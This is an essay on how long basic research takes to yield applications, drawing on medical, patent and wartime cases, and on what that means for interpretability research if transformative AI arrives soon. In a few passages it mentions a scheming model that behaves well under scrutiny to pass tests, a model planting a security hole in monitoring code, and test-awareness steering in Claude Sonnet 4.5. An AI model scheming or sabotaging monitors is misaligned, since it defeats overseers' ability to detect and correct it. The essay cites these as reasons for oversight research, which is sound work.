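# Long payoff times in basic science and the case for interpretability research under short AI timelines

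## What is the question, and what must a reader know first?

Basic research aims to understand something without a specific application in mind. Applied research tries to solve a stated practical problem. Governments fund basic research partly because it has often turned out to be useful in ways nobody planned, usually after a wait. The payoff lag is the time from a basic finding to its first practical use.

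Interpretability is the study of how and why a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI systems, produces its behaviour. Much of it is basic research. Many interpretability researchers hope it will help keep very capable AI systems safe, and many of them also expect such systems soon.

Those two expectations are hard to reconcile. In medicine, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2008) found a median of 24 years between the first description of a treatment and the first heavily cited study to claim that it worked, as David Gorski discusses in Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*. Some AI forecasts leave five or ten years. Can open-ended research into neural networks pay off in that time, and what should researchers do if it probably can't?

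### Basic research and its uses

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American wartime research, made the classic case for patience in *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945), a report to the US president that the National Science Foundation has reissued (NSF, 2023). Basic research, Bush wrote, "is performed without thought of practical ends." It produces general knowledge that helps with many practical problems but may not completely solve any of them. Applied research provides the complete answers. Bush called the accumulated knowledge "scientific capital" and thought that technology could not advance for long without additions to it.

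The argument for funding basic science is statistical. Some fraction of basic projects is certain to produce something highly useful, but nobody can predict which, so a country should fund many and let scientists follow their curiosity. The argument doesn't depend on when a discovery becomes useful, since a government that expects to be around in fifty years need not care much whether that happens in year 8 or year 40.

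The war had imposed a deadline, though, and Bush concluded that wartime medicine advanced as it did only because scientists had built up a large backlog of basic findings beforehand. Government coordination then took penicillin from the laboratory to mass production in a fraction of the time it would otherwise have needed. On this account, research under a deadline relies on earlier basic findings, which is bad news for a field that has few of them. Interpretability research that looks inside networks is such a field. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed one of its founders for the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025, described it as growing from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

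The political scientist Donald Stokes thought Bush's model was incomplete. *Completing the Bush Model*, which draws on his 1997 book *Pasteur's Quadrant*, objects to the idea that research lies somewhere on a line from basic to applied. Louis Pasteur doesn't fit on that line, because he wanted to understand microbes at the most fundamental level while working on spoiled milk and wine, anthrax in sheep and rabies in people. Stokes replaced the line with two yes-or-no questions, which sort research into four boxes.

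| | No use in mind | Use in mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr on the structure of the atom) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| **Does not seek it** | Left unnamed by Stokes, though not empty | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison on electric light) |

Stokes also denied that knowledge flows only from science to technology. Irving Langmuir won a Nobel Prize for explaining the surfaces of electronic components made by General Electric, which no scientist had seen until the company manufactured them, and the same work supported the company's patents. Interpretability resembles Langmuir's work because it also studies something manufactured. Edison, by contrast, noticed an odd effect in a heated filament and wrote it down, but did not pursue it and went back to work on the light bulb. Stokes cites a historian's remark that pursuing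 the effect might have earned Edison a share of the credit for discovering the electron.

Most interpretability research belongs in Pasteur's box if classified by motive. Few people in the field would dispute that motive, but they disagree about whether the intended use should determine the next experiment. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) gave safety as the goal of the research at Anthropic, the AI company, but advised researchers to follow their own tastes, including aesthetic ones, instead of reasoning backward from safety goals.

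### What is inside a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation. A photograph or a sentence goes in as a list of numbers, the network multiplies and adds those numbers in layer after layer, and the numbers that come out stand for a label such as "dog" or for the next word. The weights are the numbers that the network multiplies by. Training adjusts them gradually until the outputs are good, and then they stay fixed. The activations are the intermediate results, which change with every input. A neuron is a single position in a layer and holds one activation.

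Anyone with a copy of the network can read all these numbers, but it is hard to know what they mean. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. These mechanisms can be strange. For example, one small network learned to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2, by using Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, instead of adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers worked this out only after the network had learned the method.

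Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that studies a network's weights and activations. Sharkey and colleagues consider a network understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it better. Researchers break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and then test their guesses.

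Olah illustrates what the parts might be with a network that recognises photographs. Its earlier layers have detectors for a dog's snout, fur and eyes, and a later layer combines them into a detector for the whole head. Fur is a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. These detectors and the weights that join them make up a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out a particular behaviour.

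In the same example, a simple classifier trained on the earlier layer's activations will identify dogs quite accurately, because snout and fur together indicate a dog. A researcher may wrongly conclude from this that the layer already contains a dog-head detector. Olah wanted to build up from small, checkable parts because researchers who start from a plausible idea can easily find false support for it.

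Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons often respond to several kinds of feature, which makes neurons awkward units for explaining a network. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons in overlapping patterns. Researchers built sparse autoencoders to separate these patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network with a long list of candidate features, and it must rebuild the first network's activations for each input from only a few of them. If this works, the activations for a dog on a lawn might be separated into "snout", "fur" and "grass". The rebuilt activations are only approximate, and people cannot always name the features.

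A steering vector is a much cruder tool. It is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes how researchers at Anthropic made one for the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took one prompt along the lines of "you're in a test" and another along the lines of "you are talking to a real user", and compared the activations that each produced:

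*v* = *a*(test) − *a*(real user)

Subtracting *v* while the model ran made it behave less as though someone were testing it, and this did not require knowing how the model recognises a test.

### Why safety researchers want to look inside

Developers can learn a lot about a model by watching what it does, but no amount of watching can settle some worries. For example, a model that was scheming, which means behaving well under scrutiny while pursuing other aims, would look in tests much like one that wasn't. Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, gives this as a main reason to understand a model's internal mechanisms, and compares doing so to using a debugger. A programmer who prints out a few values at a time gets a patchy and perhaps misleading picture of a program, while one who uses a debugger may find several false assumptions at once.

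Safety researchers would like to be able to say that a model will *never* lie. That claim covers the worst case, including inputs unlike any that the developers tried, whereas machine learning normally deals with average performance over some range of examples. Olah's more ambitious hope was that going through a complete list of a network's features one by one might let researchers reason about everything the model could do, though Olah called this idea vague and highly speculative.

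Other uses need much less. Nanda imagines a model that puts a serious security hole into important monitoring code. Its developers would have to find out whether the model was merely confused and make a case rigorous enough to persuade others, but they would not need to understand the whole network. How long interpretability takes to become useful therefore depends a good deal on the intended use.

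### Timelines

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. An AI timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive. A probability distribution over years is a better forecast than a single year because it shows how unsure the forecaster is. Forecasters tend to ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define in different ways, or about some narrower milestone, and seldom use the term "transformative AI".

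The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance by 2065. Their timelines were shorter when they were asked about AI's impact, which is closer to the meaning of transformative AI. On average, they gave about a one-in-three chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did.

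Other forecasters expect much less time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think it likely that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil gives a later date, with a median of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, and that superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, had underestimated it even more. Eighteen months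 is a short record from which to correct a forecast about 2050, but the result is a reason to lean towards earlier dates.

If the lag is 24 years, a finding made now would reach use in 2050. The expert panel's figures imply at least an even chance that this happens before AGI arrives, but Lifland and colleagues' forecast puts AGI more than twenty years before 2050. Two people who agree on everything about interpretability can still disagree about whether to fund it because they expect AGI at different times.

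### Success, timing and lateness

The dispute became public in December 2025, when one of the field's leading teams, at Google DeepMind, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Within days, Gao and others defended open-ended work. The team now practises pragmatic interpretability, which means working on concrete safety problems with whatever method performs best and judging the work by measured results. Gao's side favours ambitious interpretability, the attempt to understand networks fully or nearly so.

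Arguments between them can easily confuse three separate questions. The first is whether the research will succeed at all. Fully understanding a large network may be impossible however long people work at it, as Gao grants. AI forecasts have no bearing on this. Neither do payoff lags, because only findings that paid off have one, so a median of 24 years doesn't show how many findings were never used. Google DeepMind's team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, but it adds that close feedback from experiments would matter even if AGI were 20 years away, because research with feedback progresses faster. That is a claim about how research succeeds rather than about the deadline, so someone with very long timelines still has to answer it.

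Whether the research will succeed *in time* depends on the payoff lag and the timeline. Both are uncertain, so the answer is a probability. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* separates this question from feasibility. Its author, who works at a company that builds interpretability tools, is confident that people can make the tools. The author also believes they can do so before superintelligent models are in wide use, but treats that as an open question. Compression, which means shortening a payoff lag through more effort, better tools or AI labour, could change the answer even if the forecasts stayed the same.

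Research that comes late can still be valuable. A half-finished account of how networks work may already support some useful tools. Human researchers might also leave the unfinished programme for AI researchers to continue, which is called a handoff. Olah thought the structure inside neural networks would be worth investigating even if safety concerns were less pressing, and that value has no deadline. A university department can count it in full, but it matters very little to someone whose only aim is to prevent a disaster in 2028.

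## How long has basic research taken to yield applications?

Much of what is known about payoff lags comes from medicine, where funders want to know how long the research they pay for takes to reach patients. A longer lag lowers the estimated return on that research. Economists estimated that the health gains from British cardiovascular research gave a return of 9% a year, assuming a lag of 17 years. The same calculation gave 13% with a lag of 10 years and 6% with a lag of 25 years.

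Slote Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, looked for the evidence behind such numbers. The three, two of whom had worked on the cardiovascular estimate, found 23 papers that put a figure on some delay in health research, but few of the figures were comparable because the researchers had measured between different events. A lag means little unless readers know which two events it separates, and people often quote the 17 years without naming either.

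### Where the 17 years came from

Three works give 17 years, each for a different part of the process. Balas and Boren (2000) gave it as the time from original research to use in practice. Grant and colleagues (2003) gave it as the time that research on the care of newborn babies took to pass through four generations of papers. Wratschko (2009) gave it as the longest time a drug takes to get from discovery to sale, with 10 years as the shortest.

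Balas and Boren reached their number by adding other people's estimates for separate stages. One of those estimates was a range of 6 to 13 years, and when Slote Morris and colleagues accounted for this, the total came to as much as 23 years. They also objected to adding estimates from different medical topics, since the total may not match the history of any actual treatment.

Grant and colleagues worked backwards from five advances. They collected the papers behind each one, then the papers that those papers cited, and so on for four generations. The four generations spanned 13 years for artificial surfactant, which helps premature babies breathe, 21 years for intravenous feeding, and 17 years for each of the other three advances. But the researchers chose to stop at four generations, and a fifth would have made every lag longer.

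Oddly, three different measurements all came to 17 years. Slote Morris and colleagues suspected that this was partly because citation indexes and people's memories go back only so far, which makes long lags hard to detect and may hold the averages down to a similar level. Four years later, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, still found no agreement about where to start measuring. They collected nearly 200 possible milestones and cut the list to 11, which run from the submission of a research proposal to when a treatment becomes standard practice.

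The end of the process is also hard to date, because treatments are sometimes used before there is evidence that they work. Doctors widely gave heart patients lidocaine as a preventive for 25 years with no evidence that it worked. Clot-dissolving drugs did have evidence behind them, and it took six years for a review of that evidence to lead to a standard recommendation. A study that measured the time to first use would count lidocaine as the quicker success.

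### From a promising finding to a treatment

The 2008 study by Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues followed each treatment the whole way instead of adding up separate stages. The researchers began with medical studies from 1990 to 2004 that had more than 1,000 citations each, and traced each treatment in those studies back to the first publication that described it. The median time was 24 years, and the middle half of the treatments took 14 to 44 years.

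This measurement tends to start too early and end too late, which makes the lag look longer. The first description may concern a chemical that nobody yet intends to use as a medicine, and Slote Morris and colleagues list gaps of up to 221 years between a treatment's first description and its first specific use. A study with a thousand citations may appear well after doctors have begun using the treatment. The payoff lag was therefore probably shorter than 24 years for some of these treatments, though it is hard to tell by how much.

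Every treatment in the 2008 study had already become prominent. In an earlier study, *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues started from promising research instead. They picked 101 papers, published in six leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly stated the work might lead to a new way of treating or preventing disease. Then they checked what had become of each one by October 2002, about twenty years later.

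Researchers had published at least one randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients get the treatment, for 27 of the 101 findings, and 19 of those had at least one trial with a favourable result. Five findings had led to a licensed treatment, but doctors used only one of these treatments extensively. If no human study had appeared within 10 to 12 years, one was unlikely to appear afterwards. In *Materializing research promises*, Ioannidis, who worked on both studies, called the rate at which major promises of basic science reach patients "inefficient and disappointing."

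These 101 findings were strong candidates, since leading journals had published them and their authors already had a medical use in mind. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* (Weber, 2013) also covered ordinary research. It classified 20 million biomedical papers by whether they dealt with animals, with cells and molecules, or with people. About 38% of the papers that dealt only with cells and molecules eventually led, through a chain of citations, to a paper about people. For those papers, the chain took about nine years.

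Nine years is much less than 24, but it covers only the time to a paper about people, and getting from there to a treatment that works takes much more. Weber treats nine years as a lower bound on the time to clinical use. The 38% is also rough, because the citation records covered only part of the literature and must have missed some of the citation chains.

### The effect of starting later

Several studies listed by Slote Morris and colleagues end at about the same event, a drug's approval for sale, but start at different points. Cockburn and Henderson (1996) used narrative histories of drug discoveries and started from the research that made each drug possible. Sternitzke (2010) started when chemists first made the compound, and DiMasi and colleagues (2003) started with clinical testing. Mansfield (1991) started from academic research and covered manufactured products more generally, including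 drugs.

| Study | Start | End | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockburn and Henderson | Enabling scientific research | Drug on the market | Mean of 28, range of 11 to 67 |
| Sternitzke | Synthesis of the chemical | US approval | 11.5 |
| DiMasi and colleagues | Clinical testing | US approval | 7.5 |
| Mansfield | Academic research | Commercial product | 7 |

The studies covered different drugs, so subtracting one row from another gives only a rough estimate of the time in between. But the first two rows are far enough apart that more than half of the 28 years seems to have passed before anyone made the compound that became the drug.

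Mansfield's seven years is harder to reconcile with Cockburn and Henderson's 28, since all three researchers said they measured from the underlying science. Most manufactured products don't need years of trials on patients, which explains some of the difference. The rest may come from how Mansfield chose the research. He asked companies about academic work from the 15 years before a product's launch, so a lag of 30 years could not have appeared in his results. Cockburn and Henderson had no such limit, and they traced the history of one drug back 67 years.

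### Papers, patents and inventions

Outside medicine, researchers often measure lags with patents, which carry a date and must cite the earlier work they build on. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017) linked nearly 5 million US patents to 32 million scientific papers, as Northwestern University's Kellogg School describes in *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office*. They assigned a distance of 1 to papers that a patent cited directly, 2 to papers that those papers cited, and so on.

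Among papers with at least one citation, 80% were connected to a later patent, directly or indirectly. When a patent cited a paper directly, the paper was about six years old on average. Indirect links typically formed within 20 years. Jones concluded that discoveries yield applications in "a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years in the future."

The 80% figure is much more encouraging than one licensed treatment for every twenty promising findings, but a patent is much easier to get than a licensed medicine. A company can patent something it never makes. Inventors may also cite a paper they didn't need, and the longer the chain of citations between a paper and a patent, the weaker the evidence that the invention depended on the paper. The figure is good evidence that science and technology are closely connected, but it can't be used as a success rate for basic research.

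The distances varied by field. Computer science patents were among the most likely to cite research papers, while patents on locks and envelopes were among the least likely. Patents directly cited mathematics papers less often than papers in any other science, although many mathematics papers were linked to patents through longer chains of citations. Interpretability is a branch of computer science, so its findings might have a fairly short path to a patent, though a patent may not be good evidence of use.

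These lags haven't always shrunk as scientific tools have improved. In *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations*, Perrons, Jaffe and Le (2020) found that the average time between the publication of a scientific finding and its use in a clean-energy patent had risen from about five years to about eight since the 1980s. They divide energy innovation into three overlapping processes: producing knowledge, turning it into working technology and bringing that technology to market. The eight years covers only the second. Some of the increase may be an artefact, since newer patents have more decades of literature to cite.

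Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, measured a different gap in a 2026 analysis of 166 inventions. He used the AI model Claude to estimate when each invention first became technically possible, then compared that date with its actual invention date. His measurement therefore starts when all the necessary parts and knowledge exist, which may be long after the basic finding.

Most of the inventions could not have come much earlier than they did, according to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time*. Powered flight, for example, needed an engine that was light for its power. Such engines appeared in about 1880, which makes the late 1880s the earliest feasible date for an aeroplane, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. But inventors could have produced the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete far sooner. The earliest feasible dates are all judgements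 about what might have happened, made with a language model's help, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single date.

Short gaps in Potter's analysis are compatible with long lags in medicine. Potter (2026), in *Technology as a Search Problem*, describes a technology as several natural phenomena working together. Edison's light bulb worked because an electric current can heat a material, very hot objects glow, and glass is transparent. A basic finding may supply only one of the phenomena an invention needs. If researchers discover the others forty years later and an inventor combines them all within a year, the payoff lag for the first finding is about forty years, while Potter's gap is one year.

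### The laser and X-rays

The laser is a well-known example of a slow payoff. An atom with extra energy eventually gives off that energy as light. According to *Amazing Light* in Invention & Technology, Albert Einstein showed in 1917 that radiation of the right wavelength can also trigger the release, a process called stimulated emission, in which the atom gives off more radiation of the same wavelength. Hecht, in *The Discovery of the Laser*, dates the idea to 1916 and notes that experiments confirmed it in the 1920s, when it seemed to be only of academic interest.

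Stimulated emission can amplify a beam because each triggered atom adds to the radiation passing through. Ordinary matter absorbs the radiation instead, because most of its atoms are not excited. Amplification requires a population inversion, a state in which most of the atoms or molecules are excited. The Soviet physicist Valentin Fabrikant proposed amplifying light by stimulated emission in 1939 but did not pursue the idea. Edward Purcell and Robert Pound produced a population inversion in a crystal in 1950, but they had no technical use in mind.

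Charles Townes, a physicist at Columbia University, wanted a source of very short microwaves, which both the military and other physicists needed. In April 1951, on a park bench in Washington, he thought of placing excited molecules inside a cavity that would reflect the radiation back and forth, so that it could trigger new emissions on every pass. By the end of 1953 his student James Gordon had a device that amplified microwaves. By April 1954 it could generate them by itself, at a power of about a hundredth of a microwatt. Townes's group called the device a maser. Radio astronomers, among others, used it as a very sensitive amplifier.

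In December 1958, Townes and Arthur Schawlow published a design for a version of the maser that would work with light. Theodore Maiman got the first laser to work on 16 May 1960, using a ruby rod inside a photographic flashlamp. A rival company copied the result within three weeks, working from press reports.

The first laser came 43 years after Einstein's theory, ten years after the first population inversion and 17 months after the 1958 paper that set out the design. People who cite the laser in support of patient funding normally mean the 43 years. That is the right figure for a funder deciding whether to support someone like Einstein, but a funder looking at the 1958 paper faced a much shorter wait.

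X-rays went into use almost at once. On 8 November 1895 the German physicist Wilhelm Röntgen noticed that a screen in his laboratory glowed when he ran a current through a nearby glass tube, even though he had covered the tube with black card. He announced the new rays at the end of December and sent colleagues a picture of the bones in his wife's hand. In January and February 1896, doctors in Europe and North America were using X-rays to find broken bones and needles lodged in flesh.

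Röntgen's discovery needed very little development. Many physics laboratories already owned the equipment, and the picture of the hand showed doctors how they could use X-rays. But physicists had been experimenting with similar tubes since the 1850s. If we count from then, the lag for X-rays was about forty years, close to the laser's.

### How the choice of method changes the lag

A researcher can nearly always find an earlier precursor to an invention. Each step back makes the measured lag longer, and there is no rule for where to stop. A defender of basic research has a reason to choose a distant precursor, while a company that wants credit for its own work has a reason to choose a recent one. Comparisons between fields are fair only if the lag is measured from the same kind of event in each, which is difficult when one field produces drugs and another produces software.

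Studies that work back from successes also leave out findings that never led to an application, and these can be the great majority. Of the 101 promising findings in the 2003 study, 74 had no published randomised trial after about two decades. A study that started from widely used treatments would have included only one of the 101.

Following findings forward solves this problem but makes long lags hard to see. Suppose half the useful findings in a field reach use after 5 years and the other half after 40. A researcher who checks in 2026 on findings from 2011 will see only the quick ones, and will report an average lag of 5 years when the true average is 22.5. Patent data have the same limitation. Ahmadpoor and Jones had patents only up to 2015, so a paper from 2010 could not show a lag of more than five years. In a young field such as interpretability, any payoff observed so far must have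 come quickly.

Studies that work backwards have a milder version of this bias. Scientists publish far more now than they did fifty years ago, so a larger share of any year's successes will have recent origins than if science had stayed the same size. This makes the typical lag look somewhat shorter than it is. The very early starting point in the 2008 study has the opposite effect, and there is no obvious way to tell which effect is larger.

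### What "decades" means

Treatments have typically taken decades to go from a first account to strong evidence that they work, and the laser came decades after Einstein's theory. But a quarter of the treatments in the 2008 study took 14 years or less, and X-rays were put to use within a few weeks. A finding can't be expected to yield an application just because decades have passed. In the 2003 study, most of the promising findings hadn't reached a trial after twenty years, and those that had gone a decade without a human study had poor prospects.

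The later stages of the process can take less than a decade. Patents follow the papers they cite by six to eight years, and the products Mansfield studied reached the market seven years after the academic research. For someone who expects transformative AI in five or ten years, the progress a line of research has already made therefore matters a great deal. The history of medical research suggests that a new attempt to understand something basic about neural networks would probably miss such a deadline, even if it eventually succeeded. A finding that engineers can already build on is closer to the stage of Townes and Schawlow's 1958 paper, and five or ten years may be enough to apply it.

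## What filled those years, and could they have been shortened?

A payoff lag of 24 years rarely means 24 years of continuous work. Part of it may be spent waiting for an idea or an instrument that nobody has yet. Scientists also need time to run experiments, and testing and official approval take longer still. Researchers have to win funding and attention, and people still have to adopt an invention once it works. Extra effort can shorten some of these parts a great deal and others hardly at all, so how much the lag could be shortened depends on which parts filled the years.

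More than a decade passed between Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin and the work in Howard Florey's laboratory that made it a drug. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?* treats that gap as normal. According to the essay, an invention first has to become possible, which may require scientific foundations, components, materials and manufacturing methods, and it also needs a market. It makes sense to ask why people were slow only after these conditions are met, and the answer usually involves how many people were working on the problem and how quickly they heard about each other's results. One reader objected that an explanation this flexible could account for any delay, which is a good reason to look at measurements.

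### The parts of a medical lag

Hanney and colleagues measured how long each stage of research took in seven case studies from heart disease and mental health. They counted from when someone had defined a treatment and chosen it for testing to when a national effort to introduce it began in the UK. Stages often overlap, so they counted each one only until the next started. For example, an early study of screening for aortic aneurysms, which are dangerous swellings in the body's main artery, ran from 1984 to 1991. The first large randomised trial began in 1989, so the earlier stage counts as five years.

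| Years between events | Amlodipine (blood pressure drug) | Olanzapine (antipsychotic drug) | Aneurysm screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery to first human research | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| First human research to start of large trials | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Start of large trials to first review of the research | 10 | 5 | 14 |
| First review to first policy statement | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Policy statement to national introduction | 0 | 0 | 1 |
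| **Total** | **23** | **20** | **26** |

About two-thirds of the time in these three cases came after the large trials had started. These figures understate the discovery stage because they start only once somebody had a treatment to test, which leaves out most of the time it took to arrive at the idea. They also end at the national recommendation, which can come well after first use. Olanzapine was on sale in Britain for years before it was recommended, so its payoff lag, measured to first use, was well under 20 years.

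Cognitive behavioural therapy for depression took 49 years. The last ten came after the first policy statement, and a shortage of trained therapists held the treatment back. Extra money can fix a shortage like that, and the health service eventually paid to train more therapists.

Other delays had a purpose. Screening finds some aneurysms that would never have burst, and surgery on them puts patients at risk without benefiting them, so doctors needed a large trial to learn whether screening did more good than harm. Hanney and colleagues therefore wanted to reserve the word "lag" for delays that serve no purpose. The amount of testing needed also depends on the circumstances. HIV drugs had the shortest development times in one comparison, because American regulators let companies apply for approval without finishing large trials.

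Hanney and colleagues suspected that queues for money or for regulators' time caused part of the delay. Moving one project to the front of a queue makes the others wait longer, and a crash programme does this in nearly every queue at once. A shorter lag for one treatment therefore doesn't necessarily mean faster progress in medicine as a whole.

### Three attempts at speed

Scientists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. The project lacked serious backing for nearly half of those six and a half years. In October 1939 the American government's uranium committee set aside $6,000 for experiments. In March 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb might need as little as a pound of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. President Roosevelt did not formally authorise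 the project until January 1942.

After that, money was hardly a constraint. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, puts the cost at $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946 ($22 billion in 2008 dollars), about fifteen times the original estimate of $148 million. Over 90% went to building factories and producing the uranium and plutonium for the bombs. Nobody knew which bomb fuel would be practical to produce, so the managers built plants for enriched uranium and plutonium at the same time. This was wasteful by ordinary standards, but they didn't have to wait for one approach to fail before trying the other.

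The National Cancer Act of 1971 set off a steep rise in American spending on cancer research. The National Cancer Institute received more than $170 billion, adjusted for inflation, between 1950 and 2012. McNamee and Ledley found that the number of cancer drugs approved each year changed little until the late 1980s, about 16 years after funding began to climb (*Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation*, 2017).

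McNamee and Ledley wanted to know whether the science had needed that long to mature. To measure maturity, they counted the papers published in each area of research behind 138 cancer drugs. Papers in a typical area accumulate slowly at first, then almost exponentially, and then more slowly again as researchers run into limits. They treated the area as beginning when rapid growth started and as mature when growth slowed. Some of the drugs were biological products, such as antibodies, or chemicals designed to act on a known target in the body. Regulators approved 86% of the drugs in these two groups only after the research behind them had matured. On average, approval came 44 years after the area began and 14 years after it matured.

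Trials and official review accounted for little of the wait. For cancer drugs approved between 1990 and 2006, they took 7 years on average, out of 41 years from the beginning of the research area to approval. Doubling the speed of trials and review would have cut the total to 37.5 years, while doubling the speed of the earlier work would have cut it to 24.

McNamee and Ledley acknowledge that a count of papers is a crude measure of knowledge. They also couldn't rule out reverse causation, where academic publishing slows because a drug is already close to approval.

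The Covid vaccines are the best-known recent example of rapid development. A messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine gives the body's cells instructions for making one of a virus's proteins, so the immune system learns to recognise that protein. Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and British regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccine against it on 2 December. The US government spent roughly $30 billion on mRNA vaccines during the pandemic, mostly to buy doses.

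The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes mRNA technology as the product of decades of exploration. In 1990 researchers injected mRNA into the muscles of mice, and the cells made the protein it coded for. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported a chemical change that stops mRNA from provoking inflammation. Karikó had struggled for years to win grants for this work. IFP attributes part of the delay to structural frictions, which suggests that the exploration could have taken less time.

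In 2020, vaccine companies overlapped the stages of testing and began manufacturing before they had the final results. Widespread infection also shortened the trials, because researchers can't tell whether a vaccine works until enough volunteers have caught the disease. None of this would have helped much in 1990, because most of the methods used to design the 2020 vaccines didn't exist yet.

### Does the main principle have to come first?

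These cases suggest that a crash programme can greatly shorten development once scientists know the main principle, but helps much less when they don't. Physicists knew about fission before the Manhattan Project started, and vaccine designers knew how to deliver mRNA before the pandemic. The cancer programme began before scientists had worked out much of the biology that later drugs relied on, and it took far longer to produce results.

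Failures fit the pattern too. Researchers have tested HIV vaccines with great urgency for more than three decades and have failed repeatedly. Investors put more than $5 billion into gene therapy companies before 2012. According to McNamee and Ledley, most of it went into techniques that were less than halfway through their growth, and none of those investments led to a product. An earlier study by their group, of drugs approved between 2010 and 2014, found that drugs spent 11.3 years in clinical development if they entered it before the science had matured, and 8.4 years if they entered it afterwards.

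Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed a similar idea in *Nature* in December 2008, as guidance for technology policymakers, according to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. One of their rules, as listed in the blog post *three rules for technological fixes*, is that research is most likely to help decisively with a social problem when it improves an existing standardised technical core. Another is that people must be able to judge the effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Vaccines meet both conditions. *The Vaccine Exception*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites more than 200 years of practical experience, during which researchers could see whether vaccinated people were protected.

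There is also substantial evidence against this reading, some of it from the cancer study. Researchers found 65 of the 138 drugs by screening, which means testing many substances for a desired effect without needing to know why they work. Regulators approved 68% of those drugs before the related science had matured, so useful treatments arrived without the understanding that the designed drugs depended on. Steering vectors are somewhat similar, because they too can work without an explanation.

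Knowing the principle isn't always enough either. After the 1973 oil crisis, the US government spent $118 billion, in 2008 dollars, on energy research over 35 years. That is more than it spent on either the Manhattan Project or the $98 billion Apollo programme, but Stine notes that people generally regard the results as less successful. Chemists had known for decades how to make liquid fuel from coal, but the government's Synthetic Fuels Corporation closed in 1986 after energy prices fell and political support faded. Stine's comparison suggests that the bomb and the Moon landing succeeded instead because each had a single clear goal and the government was the customer, whereas energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and private buyers had to want the result.

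Hindsight can also make people too confident that scientists already knew the main principle. When Roosevelt authorised the bomb project, nobody had yet produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team did that in Chicago in December 1942. The bomb tested in 1945 used plutonium, which chemists had identified only in 1941. If the reactor had failed, people might now cite the Manhattan Project as an example of starting too soon.

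The cancer programme may have achieved more than its first 16 years suggest. Annual publications on cancer closely tracked funding, and the later drugs drew on that research. Nobody knows when those drugs would have arrived without the extra money. The safest conclusion is that targeted products usually need a mature science, though trial and error can sometimes get results without one. A crash programme launched too early may still be worthwhile, but it will mostly fund science and is unlikely to deliver products as quickly as the Manhattan Project did.

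### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Speeding up one part of a lag leaves the other parts as long as before. Suppose that a lag lasts *L* years, that a share *s* of it cannot be hurried, and that the rest goes *k* times faster. Then

new lag = *L* × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

If half of a 24-year lag cannot be shortened and the other half goes five times faster, the lag falls to 24 × (0.5 + 0.5/5), or 14.4 years. Even if the second half took no time, the lag would still be 12 years. Computer engineers use the same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program runs with extra processors.

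| Share of a 24-year lag that cannot be hurried | Rest goes 2 times faster | Rest goes 5 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.2 years | 6.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 25% | 15 years | 9.6 years | 6 years |
| 50% | 18 years | 14.4 years | 12 years |

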